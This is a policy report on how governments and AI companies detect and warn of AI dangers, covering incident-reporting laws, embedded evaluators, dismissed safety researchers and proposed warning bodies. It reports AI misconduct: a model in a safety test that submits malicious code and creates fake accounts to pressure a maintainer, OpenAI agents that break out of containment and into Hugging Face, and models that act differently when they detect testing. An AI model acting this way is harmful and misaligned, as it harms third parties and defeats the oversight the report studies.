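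### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

The government has shown that it can act quickly without a warning office. On 12 June, ten days after the president signed the order and seven weeks before the framework was ready, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. The controls removed the models from public access altogether, although the Brennan Center (2026) described the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5.

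On 26 June the department cleared Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to a small set of government-approved organisations, according to Stratfor, a geopolitical analysis company. The same day OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The government lifted the restrictions on Anthropic on 1 July (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*), and a week later it allowed OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 widely.

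The Commerce Department acted before any office had a standing duty to judge such models and explain the danger. Intelligence reformers have usually worried about the opposite case, in which someone gives a warning and nobody acts. Saif Khan, a former Biden technology adviser, complained to Politico of an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for approving models, as quoted by PYMNTS. He said the administration had done no preparatory work and had not hired the experts it needed.

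The withdrawal may still have been the right decision. Conner, of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, accepts in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But the models returned after 19 days, and outsiders have no public record that shows why. The danger may have been real until Anthropic fixed something, or the withdrawal may have been a false alarm. An office that had to write down its judgement beforehand could at least learn which explanation was correct.

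Conner argues that these interventions amount to a licensing system that is voluntary "in name only". *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a group more sympathetic to the industry, reaches much the same conclusion. If this is right, the interventions give developers more reason to show the government their models, because refusing could hurt them, but also more reason to keep quiet about an alarming test result, because they could lose a product by reporting it.

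### The case for a voluntary approach

The administration argues that the United States leads in AI because it has refused to burden developers with regulation. In the order's opening section, the White House credits the removal of "bureaucratic constraints" with encouraging growth and investment, and promises to work closely with industry so that secure technology reaches users quickly. Its memorandum adds the military argument that red tape slowed the adoption of AI in the United States while competitors kept building their own systems. On this view, slow approval is itself dangerous because it could leave Americans defending themselves with worse tools than their attackers have.

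Voluntary arrangements also have some advantages for warning. Developers know their models better than any agency does, and engineers may speak more freely to a partner than to a regulator. Agencies can change a voluntary test in weeks, whereas tests written into law may be out of date by the time the law takes effect. The James Madison Institute adds that officials with the power to block models could use it to demand political concessions. Since 2024, leading developers have submitted models for testing without being legally required to, which gives the case for voluntary arrangements some support.

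One weakness is that developers can leave, or withhold a model, when they have the most to hide. OpenAI's incident suggests another, which is that even a company that means to be open can share only what it has noticed. OpenAI did not know what its models had done to Hugging Face until 20 July.

Most of the administration's argument concerns what the government should require of companies, so it is a much weaker reason to leave the government's own duties vague. The president could keep every test voluntary and still order one office to read whatever companies share, compare it with intelligence from abroad and report serious dangers to the White House.

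## Reporting duties in US states, Europe and Britain, and outside assessors inside AI companies

The US federal government mostly depends on what AI companies choose to tell it, but California, New York and the European Union (EU) require some reports. Since September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have also agreed to let outside assessors work inside the companies. Both arrangements could alert people outside the developer to signs of danger, as long as the signs count as reportable and someone who receives them has to judge what they mean.

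### Who must report, and how soon

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to the statute as reproduced by CounselStack. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

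New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026. Developers will have 72 hours to report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to a law firm's summary, DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York has a similar 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

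The reporting period also starts at different points in the two states. In New York it starts once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the company cannot gain time by delaying a formal conclusion. Under California's statute, the 15 days start when the incident is discovered, though an analysis for the State Assembly counted them from the incident itself.

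The EU's AI Act has required similar reports since August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the threshold in the two states. Their developers must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, turns this into deadlines:

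- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

Developers that don't sign the code, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, must show in some other way that they comply. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the Act's separate duties for high-risk AI systems.

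Suppose a developer learns on 1 March 2027 that it lost control of a model, which then broke into a hospital's computers and caused a patient's death. It would have to report to New York by 4 March, to Brussels by 6 March under the code, and to California by 16 March. None of the three laws requires the offices receiving these reports to compare them.

### What counts as an incident

New York recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the amendment brought some key definitions into line with California's. Three of the four require that harm has already happened:

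- someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and this leads to death or injury;
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a "catastrophic risk" comes true, which means an incident that contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion of damage.

The fourth kind is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. This is the only one of the four kinds that could produce a warning before anyone is hurt. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it could have qualified only as this kind, if at all. The EU code's category for cybersecurity breaches fits the break-in better, but the Act covers models on the European market, and most of the activity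 came from an unreleased prototype.

Regular summaries of companies' risk assessments are better suited to strategic warning. New York requires developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million to submit a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. California requires quarterly summaries too, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. An official who read several companies' summaries side by side might see a danger growing before any incident occurred. But California's emergency office must restrict reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know. The restriction protects secrets from thieves and competitors, though it could also exclude a specialist who would understand the reports, as the Magic distribution list did in 1941.

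### What the offices do with the reports

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| Main deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Action on a report | May share it with other parts of government | May share it with other parts of government | May demand documents, test the model or order changes |
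| First public summary | 2027 | 2028 | No fixed date |

Most of the powers in the table are optional. New York's office must collect reports and monitor compliance, and it can write rules, but it has no explicit duty to judge whether incidents at different companies point to the same danger. An incident report can be very short. According to IRMI, which publishes guidance for insurers, it must give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can also report incidents, which would help a company that an AI agent had attacked.

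None of these offices appears to have published any account of the reports it has received. California exempts the reports from its public records law, according to a copy of the bill posted by the law firm Sidley. CalMatters (2025) reported that legislators and the governor can see them, possibly with trade secrets removed. New York's annual summary will be anonymous and aggregated, so readers may not learn much about any one incident. An incident there in January 2027 might not appear in a public summary for a year.

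A company that fails to report to New York faces a fine of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, New York's highest fine would be 0.03% of revenue, and the EU's would be 3%, or $300 million. If reporting an incident might prevent a company from releasing a valuable model, New York's fine gives it little reason to report.

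### Britain's tester without regulatory power

Britain's AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced models with the developers' cooperation. It cannot compel a developer to submit a model, report an incident or delay a release.

During one of the institute's tests in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards and left it connected to the internet. In October, the institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that no harm had resulted. When it replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make the model attack less often. Newer Claude models attacked less, but their responses also more often included statements that they were being tested,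 which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

Anthropic published its own assessment the same month and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Outsiders could therefore compare two accounts, the institute's and the company's, which neither California nor New York law would have guaranteed. However, the institute cannot make a developer act on its findings. Both states impose reporting duties only on developers, so a tester that notices a danger first has no matching duty to report it.

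### METR inside Anthropic

Outside evaluators used to do most of their testing on finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing misses dangers that arise during training or internal use. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, also points out that many risks depend on a company's procedures as well as its models. An assessor would have to see, for example, how staff respond to an alert.

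On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to Dmytro Syzov (2026) of the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, the team's six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic compared the team to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks, though METR is there at Anthropic's invitation and lacks the legal powers that bank examiners have.

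Anthropic said it could not veto METR's reports and could require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. Yet for an assessment published three weeks later, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

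The assessment examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The threshold works like an indicator, and an outside assessor read it differently from the company. The public learned of the disagreement on 5 November, almost four months after the date of the models.

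A company's formal rights are a poor guide to how much it will remove from a review. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of an earlier review or redacted anything in it, but it did neither (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers had seen only the internal version of the risk report. Assessors with more access can find more, but they also learn more that a company wants to keep from its competitors.

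A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for the full version of METR's research assessment. On 4 December, Pip White (2026), who heads the company's UK and Ireland business, refused because the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day that information could be withheld from publication and still be shared with Parliament. Byrne asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

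The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra goes further in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), arguing that such evidence should be public. An accountant can check a company's books against settled rules, but there is no agreed way to measure whether an AI system might escape human control. Other researchers therefore need to see the evidence to find mistakes in an assessor's judgement. Anthropic's worry about helping competitors is also reasonable, since a faster race could leave less time for safety work. Byrne's proposal addresses that worry better than full publication would, but it would help with warning only if the committee had staff able to judge the evidence.

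### Narrower access at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" for evaluators in September. Later that month, the company published principles for outside assessors, including that it should have time to fix problems before publication, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, whose tasks and terms differ:

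- **Apollo Research** will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine their developers' control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It plans two public reports.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results. It also intends to test the company's monitoring.
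- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.
- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will help monitor training. It will publish some findings, but mainly advise OpenAI's researchers.

OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. According to Apollo, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), redactions may cover the evidence behind a conclusion, but OpenAI cannot request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

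Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a stricter limit on publication. Transluce's staff can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they cannot publish results about such models, for which outsiders have the least other evidence. The complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes there. The published terms do not mention any way for Transluce to report to a government office.

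Delaying publication can be sensible, because publishing a way to disable a safeguard before OpenAI has fixed the flaw would help attackers. But assessors could still confidentially warn a government office at once if the agreement allowed it.

Critics told NPR that the programme fell well short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments existed yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors. In September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) had also noted the lack of standards. Mowshowitz criticised the programme's limits but welcomed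 it because no one was forcing OpenAI to admit assessors.

### Three dismissals and the right to talk to assessors

On 9 October, five weeks before the programme began, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

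The three researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He reported being told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was his job. The three also wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

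The public record does not show what information was shared or which rules covered it, so an outsider cannot tell whose account is right. A company may have good reason to enforce confidentiality even against people with a sincere safety concern. But employees who don't know which conversations with an assessor are safe will probably say less, even if OpenAI's decision was justified.

The rules for Apollo give OpenAI control over its employees' conversations with the assessors. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, NPR reported. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects readers from rumours, and Apollo may say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. However, the rules leave employees outside the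 list no confidential way to tell the assessors that a manager is ignoring a danger.

California's law protects staff responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents when they report dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. It does not list outside assessors such as METR, so it would not clearly protect staff who report to them.

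### Where the channels could meet

METR comes closest to seeing evidence from several companies at once. Before it sent staff into Anthropic, it assessed the risks of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, so METR could notice a pattern that no single developer would recognise, such as models at two companies learning to avoid the same kind of monitoring. But METR has no legal duty to look for such patterns and no power to demand more information.

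Relying on METR for this comparison also risks common-cause failure. If METR misreads a kind of behaviour, the mistake could affect its assessments of several companies. Companies' reports to states and assessors' reports have a similar shared weakness, because both depend heavily on what a company's own monitoring has recorded. When that monitoring misses something, the company has nothing to report to California, and its assessors may have nothing to examine.

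A single federal standard could give the federal government and New York the same information, because New York may accept reports made under a federal rule at least as strict as its own if the developer sends the state copies. But the Trump administration wants federal law to override state AI rules and has told agencies to challenge those it considers too burdensome. If it succeeds before creating a federal reporting duty, state offices could stop receiving reports before any federal office starts to receive them.

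The EU's AI Office comes closer to being a responsible office than either state's office, because it can demand documents and order a developer to restrict a model. Independent experts on the Act's scientific panel can also alert it to a danger. But the AI Office cannot count on seeing what American states receive or what assessors leave out of their public reports. Suppose Transluce finds that an internal OpenAI model is disabling its monitors, and another developer reports similar behaviour to New York. Transluce's finding would go to OpenAI's board committee and the other company's report to the Department of Financial Services, and nobody would have the job of reading both.

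## Designing a national AI warning body from the reform record

No American office has the job of reading everything that AI companies tell states, outside assessors and federal agencies. Several proposals from 2026 would partly fill that gap, and the record of intelligence reform since Pearl Harbor helps in judging them. But most of those reforms aimed to detect an enemy's attack, and an AI catastrophe could differ from an attack in ways that change how a warning body should work.

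### Where the comparison with surprise attacks weakens

In 1941 and 2001, the government itself held most of the evidence that later looked important. With AI, "the most important data points come from outside government, in private companies", as Benjamin Buchanan, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, told the House Intelligence Committee. Merging or coordinating agencies, the usual American remedy, would therefore pool only a small part of the evidence. An AI warning body needs reports from companies, preferably required by law, and enough engineers to understand them.

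An AI warning body may also face dangers with no enemy behind them. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) points out that military surprises have usually had a perpetrator who intended them, but that technology can cause great disruption without anyone intending it. Grabo's five questions about an adversary's aims would not have helped before the Hugging Face break-in, because no leader had decided to attack. Analysts would have had to ask what the models could do, what they tended to do when a task was hard, and whether the safeguards would hold. Unlike Cold War analysts, they could have asked the developer to run the model again under different conditions, though a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Terrorists and foreign governments could still misuse AI deliberately, so the body would need intelligence analysts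 as well as people who test models.

In October 1973 Israeli analysts knew that Egypt had an army and had to judge whether it would attack. AI researchers, by contrast, disagree about whether some of the feared dangers exist, especially a loss of control severe enough to kill large numbers of people. If a warning body hires from only one side of this dispute, its assessments will reflect that side's assumptions. If every member must agree on the text, the body will publish the kind of bland conclusions that critics disliked in the Watch Committee. It could instead have each side write down what evidence would change its mind, and recommend cheap precautions while the dispute continues.

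An AI incident may also unfold faster than people can report it. Jen Easterly, who led CISA from 2021 to 2025, writes in *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026) that the agents that attacked Hugging Face took more than 17,000 actions before the company contained them. Spread evenly over three days, that is about four actions a minute. No committee could deliver a tactical warning at that speed, so developers need automatic monitoring and someone on duty with the authority to stop a model. A national body is better suited to strategic warning, but this too would become harder if AI greatly accelerated AI research. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which a company's research speeds up tenfold. At that pace, a week between meetings would bring ten weeks of progress at the old rate.

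Finally, there are few past cases to learn from. Cold War analysts improved their indicator lists after each crisis, but nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, so nobody knows how often a particular sign precedes one. Near misses provide only limited evidence. Suppose models have escaped from their test environments 20 times without a disaster. If each escape had a 14% chance of causing one, 20 harmless escapes in a row would still happen about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05), so this record rules out only fairly high risks. A warning body could learn faster by forecasting lesser events, such as whether a behaviour seen at one company will appear at another within six months, and checking its forecasts.

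### The 2024 proposal and what has happened since

Wasil and colleagues examined how the federal government would handle three emergencies: a loss of control, the theft of a powerful model by foreign hackers, and the use of a public model to make biological weapons. They recommended an AI emergency preparedness unit to forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate departments and alert national security advisers. They also wanted officials to interview developers' staff regularly, run a hotline, station inspectors inside companies and hold drills. In their loss-of-control scenario, some employees see the danger coming but do not know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously.

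Some of this now exists in another form. Anthropic and OpenAI have admitted outside assessors, though by invitation and not as government inspectors. California requires incident reports, New York will from January 2027, and the White House's Super Intelligence Force has told companies to report incidents. There is much less public evidence of drills and response plans. The dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers suggests that a worried employee may still not know whom it is safe to tell. The scenario also looks less remote. Its fictional safety teams fear that a model may soon hack its way out of a secure research environment, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026.

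### A weekly council

Easterly proposed an AI risks council that would meet weekly. Technical leaders from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI would join the government's top intelligence and security officials to examine incidents, near misses and newly discovered capabilities, including those of Chinese models. They would ask what "the most dangerous plausible story" behind the signals was, and what to do now if it were true.

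Each meeting would produce a classified assessment of the most plausible scenarios, the evidence for and against each, the gaps in knowledge and the steps that would reduce the risk. The assessment would go to one senior White House official accountable for the follow-up. That official could order more government testing, convene an emergency response and raise the gravest risks with the president.

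Easterly argued that none of this needs a new agency or a new law. Her model was CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, in which competing companies shared sensitive information about threats with the government. She considered it imperfect but said it showed that fierce rivals will cooperate on security when the government brings them together for a purpose. The collaborative lacked a regular schedule and an official who had to act on the results.

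### A legal duty to report

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) on 25 June. The Commerce Department would decide which models and developers it covers. A developer would then have seven days to report to the department once it knew, or reasonably believed, that one of these things had happened:

- a model appeared to be trying to deceive its operators, get around safeguards or resist shutdown;
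- someone stole the model's weights or made a credible attempt to, or the model tried to copy them out without permission;
- a model had capabilities that could seriously help with cyberattacks or with making weapons of mass destruction;
- a model showed, without prompting, that it could greatly speed up AI research in a way that might threaten national security or public safety;
- a serious danger of one of these kinds passed only through luck, and not because of the developer's safeguards.

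This list comes closer to strategic warning than the state laws do, because it includes dangerous capabilities and near misses. In late May, for example, a team at OpenAI saw agents getting forbidden access to the internet. If the Act had been in force, the company would arguably have had to file a report in early June, more than a month before the break-in, unless it could attribute the behaviour to a test designed to provoke it.

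The bill also tries to make it safe for companies to report incidents. Nobody could use a report as evidence in a lawsuit against the company that filed it, and regulators could not use it to punish the company for the incident itself. The government could still act on the report to prevent harm and sue using evidence it found independently. A company that failed to report could owe up to $2 million for each day.

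Commerce's own duties are lighter. It "may" work with other agencies to analyse and act on reports, and may share them with intelligence agencies. It must tell ten congressional leaders and committee chairs about each report, within 48 hours if the danger is imminent or under way and otherwise within 30 days. The Secretary would therefore have to judge how urgent each report is, but would not have to assess what several reports mean together.

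A later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would shorten the deadline to 72 hours and let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would receive the reports, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Trahan's office.

### More money, legal cover and mission centers

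The main argument for a larger CAISI is that reports are of little use to an office that cannot understand them. On 25 June the House Science Committee voted unanimously to put the center into law and authorise $20 million a year for it, double the current maximum, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte, who sponsored the bill, called that amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right amount. CNAS noted that outside groups have recommended between $59 million and $100 million. Even $100 million would be about $1 for every $7,000 that leading American companies were projected to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026.

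CNAS also suggested extending the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to cover AI risks explicitly. The act protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. The antitrust authorities could add guidance that companies may work together in good faith on keeping models under control. Uncertainty about the law can stop people from sharing even when they are free to, as the FBI's misunderstandings of the wall showed in 2001. Clearer protection removes that obstacle but does not itself motivate companies to share.

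The House Intelligence Committee wants ODNI to organise more intelligence work around missions instead of agencies. A mission center would bring together analysts, collectors and technical experts, tell agencies what to collect and hold them to milestones. The committee did not propose one for AI, but AI fits its description of threats that fall between agencies. The committee also wants agencies to tell private companies more about the threats they face and to learn from what companies see. An AI mission center would be most useful for watching foreign models and people trying to steal American models, but it would start within a much reduced ODNI.

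### How the proposals do on the five-part test

| What a responsible office needs | Weekly council | AI Incident Reporting Act | Larger CAISI | Wider protection for sharing | AI mission center |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to all relevant information | Partial: companies attend by choice | Partial: companies must report what they notice | Partial: developers agree to tests | Partial: companies may share | Partial: sees intelligence, but few company secrets |
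| A duty to judge it | Yes: an assessment every week | Gap: Commerce "may" analyse reports | Partial: judges models it tests | Gap | Yes, if its charter requires it |
| Power to ask for more | Partial: can order government tests, but not demand a model | Partial: subpoenas, but to check compliance | Gap: developers can decline | Gap | Partial: can direct intelligence collection |
| A route to a decision-maker | Yes: a White House official | Yes: the Commerce Secretary and Congress | Partial: several levels below the president | Gap | Partial: through the DNI |
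| Answering for failure | Partial: one named official, but secret assessments | Partial: for passing reports on | Partial: for its tests | Gap | Partial: for its milestones |

No proposal is sufficient on its own, but three of them complement one another. The Act would require companies to report, CAISI would supply people who can test whether a report is right, and the council would have to interpret the reports alongside secret intelligence. Combining them would take one change to the Act, requiring Commerce to send every report to the council.

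### Three faults of earlier reforms

Directors of Central Intelligence had to coordinate agencies they did not control, and Easterly's official could be in a similar position. Without a law, the official could order a government test but could not make a company hand over the model. A White House office could also lack resources. The National Cyber Director's office, for example, must oversee a new national strategy, while the president's budget would hold it to 85 staff and cut its funding by $3 million, according to Lawfare. The FRONTIER Act as introduced gave its new Under Secretary no money and no power to investigate, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis from the Canary Institute. The bill also did not require the Commerce Secretary to act on the reports. The AI Incident Reporting Act has nearly the opposite fault, because it lets Commerce issue subpoenas and impose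 fines but does not require it to judge the danger.

Some of the legislation also seems aimed at preventing a repeat of the last event. After the Hugging Face break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Better containment is worth having, but it would not stop a contained model from helping a customer design a weapon. Moran's bill predates the break-in, covers several kinds of danger and lets Commerce add others. The council's open question is broader still because it does not limit members to a list.

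The council faces the greatest risk of closure, because a body created by executive order can be abolished by another order. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major hacks, began under an executive order in 2022 and had no subpoena power. The Department of Homeland Security dissolved it in January 2025, while it was investigating the Chinese group Salt Typhoon. *Congress moves at tech pace* contrasts this with the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents and has lasted about sixty years under a law. But a law doesn't guarantee that a body will last, as the short life of the biosecurity center showed. A draft bill of June 2026 would have given CAISI $100 million a year but ended its powers after three years, according to ArcaMax, a news syndicator. A useful safeguard would forbid any closure until the government has published who will take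 over each duty.

Waiting for a law also has drawbacks. Eleven AI bills had cleared House committees by mid-September, but none had reached the floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In November, the New York Times reported that committees were fighting over which of them should lead, as summarised in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026). Obernolte and Trahan have since published a revised outline of their bill, which would put a Senate-confirmed official in charge of a new Commerce office.

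A president could avoid this delay by starting the council with an order, then asking Congress for a permanent version once the council's members had learned what powers they lacked. Both the CIA's forerunner and NCTC began this way, and Congress gave each a basis in law within about eighteen months.

### A dangerous capability in an unreleased model

Suppose that on a Monday, testers at an AI company find that an unreleased model can, without human help, take over a common type of pump controller in water treatment plants. The company's staff already use the model, but nobody outside the company has been harmed. The NSA has reports that foreign hackers are studying the same controllers. A second AI company has seen a weaker version of the ability in its own model.

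Under present rules, the first company probably owes no one an immediate report. California and New York define incidents mainly by harm, and the model has not deceived its developer. The finding might appear in the company's next quarterly risk summary to California, up to three months later. Until then the company has several options:

- It can tell the manufacturer or the Gold Eagle clearinghouse about the flaw in the controller, which would help to get that flaw repaired but might not reveal that the model can find others.
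- It can ask the NSA whether the model meets the threshold for the voluntary framework.
- It can let CAISI test the model.
- It can report to the Super Intelligence Force, although an ability that nobody has used may not count as an incident.
- It can say nothing.

*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) asked whether a lab in this position would tell the world, notify the government confidentially or quietly patch the problem. More than two years later, the choice is still largely the company's. If the company reports the finding to the NSA, someone there may connect it with the foreign hackers, and the present system will have worked. If the company reports it to CAISI, no published rule requires CAISI to forward it to the NSA, and the second company's evidence may reach neither agency.

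Under Easterly's proposal, the council might meet that Thursday. The company's representative describes the finding, the second company adds its own, and an intelligence official mentions the hackers. In the most dangerous plausible case, the hackers steal the model, or get a similar one, and attack many plants at once. In a more reassuring case, the model succeeded only because the testers used an old controller. The White House official orders a government test on current equipment, and the council gets the result a week later. If the model fails the test, the alarm will have taken a week of some engineers' time. If it succeeds, CISA can tell water plants to disconnect the controllers from the internet while the manufacturer writes a patch.

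This version assumes that the company would describe an unreleased model in front of its competitors, which is unlikely. Companies would need to report to a small government staff before the meeting, and the staff could then present the evidence without naming its source. A reporting law would help because a company might otherwise tell no one. Moran's bill would give the first company seven days to report, and the next meeting could be up to seven days after that, so the council could hear of a danger as late as two weeks after the company did. That delay is acceptable for a capability nobody has used yet but much too long for an attack in progress, so the council would also need a duty officer who can act between meetings.

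If the test succeeds and the official wants the company to stop using the model internally, Easterly's proposal gives the official no power to require this. The government could use export controls again, as it did against Anthropic in June, but it is unclear how well these would work on a model that has not left the company. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would explicitly cover internal use.

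### Objections to a warning body

Classified assessments are hard to check, so a council could be wrong for years without the public finding out. The House Intelligence Committee considers overclassification a lasting problem in the intelligence agencies. But companies will not describe their best models in public, and attackers would read anything the council published. A reasonable compromise is to publish the number of warnings and the accuracy of past forecasts after a delay, and to show Congress the full assessments. Moran's bill could also include more recipients. Eight of the ten leaders it names belong to the majority party in their chamber, and it omits the committees' senior minority members.

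The companies whose models are under discussion would also sit on the council, and they would have reasons to play down their own problems and dwell on China's. Technology executives such as Marc Andreessen and Jensen Huang already sit on a presidential advisory council and have helped to shape policy, according to Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration's susceptibility to outside interests undermines trust in its ability to oversee AI. But the government needs the companies' knowledge, so their representatives could present evidence and answer questions, then leave before officials write the assessment. A larger CAISI would make this division possible by letting officials run their own tests instead of taking a company's word.

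A weekly schedule creates many chances for a false alarm. If the official wrongly took a drastic step after 5% of assessments, they would make two or three such mistakes a year, with a 93% chance of at least one. To keep that chance to 10%, the official could be wrong only about 0.2% of the time. Most assessments should therefore lead to minor steps, such as another test, and withdrawing a model should require much stronger evidence. The council should also be free to report that nothing has changed. Otherwise its members may look for something alarming to report, and readers may resent its warnings as products of a deadline, as one official did in the Cold War system.

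Political pressure is harder to prevent by design. The president would listen to Easterly's official because the president chose that person, but the official could lose the job by bringing unwelcome news. Analysts can also censor themselves. The House Intelligence Committee says that after the bombing of the USS Cole in 2000, CIA analysts stopped distributing written reports on who was responsible because they presumed the government did not want them. Moving the council to an independent agency would protect it better but put it further from the president, and presidents have often listened to someone else. It may be better to keep the council in the White House and give members the right to send Congress a written dissent that the official cannot edit. The power to restrict a model should belong to someone else, so that nobody can use a warning to extract favours from a company.

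### Resilience as an alternative

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan instead emphasise resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on its capabilities.

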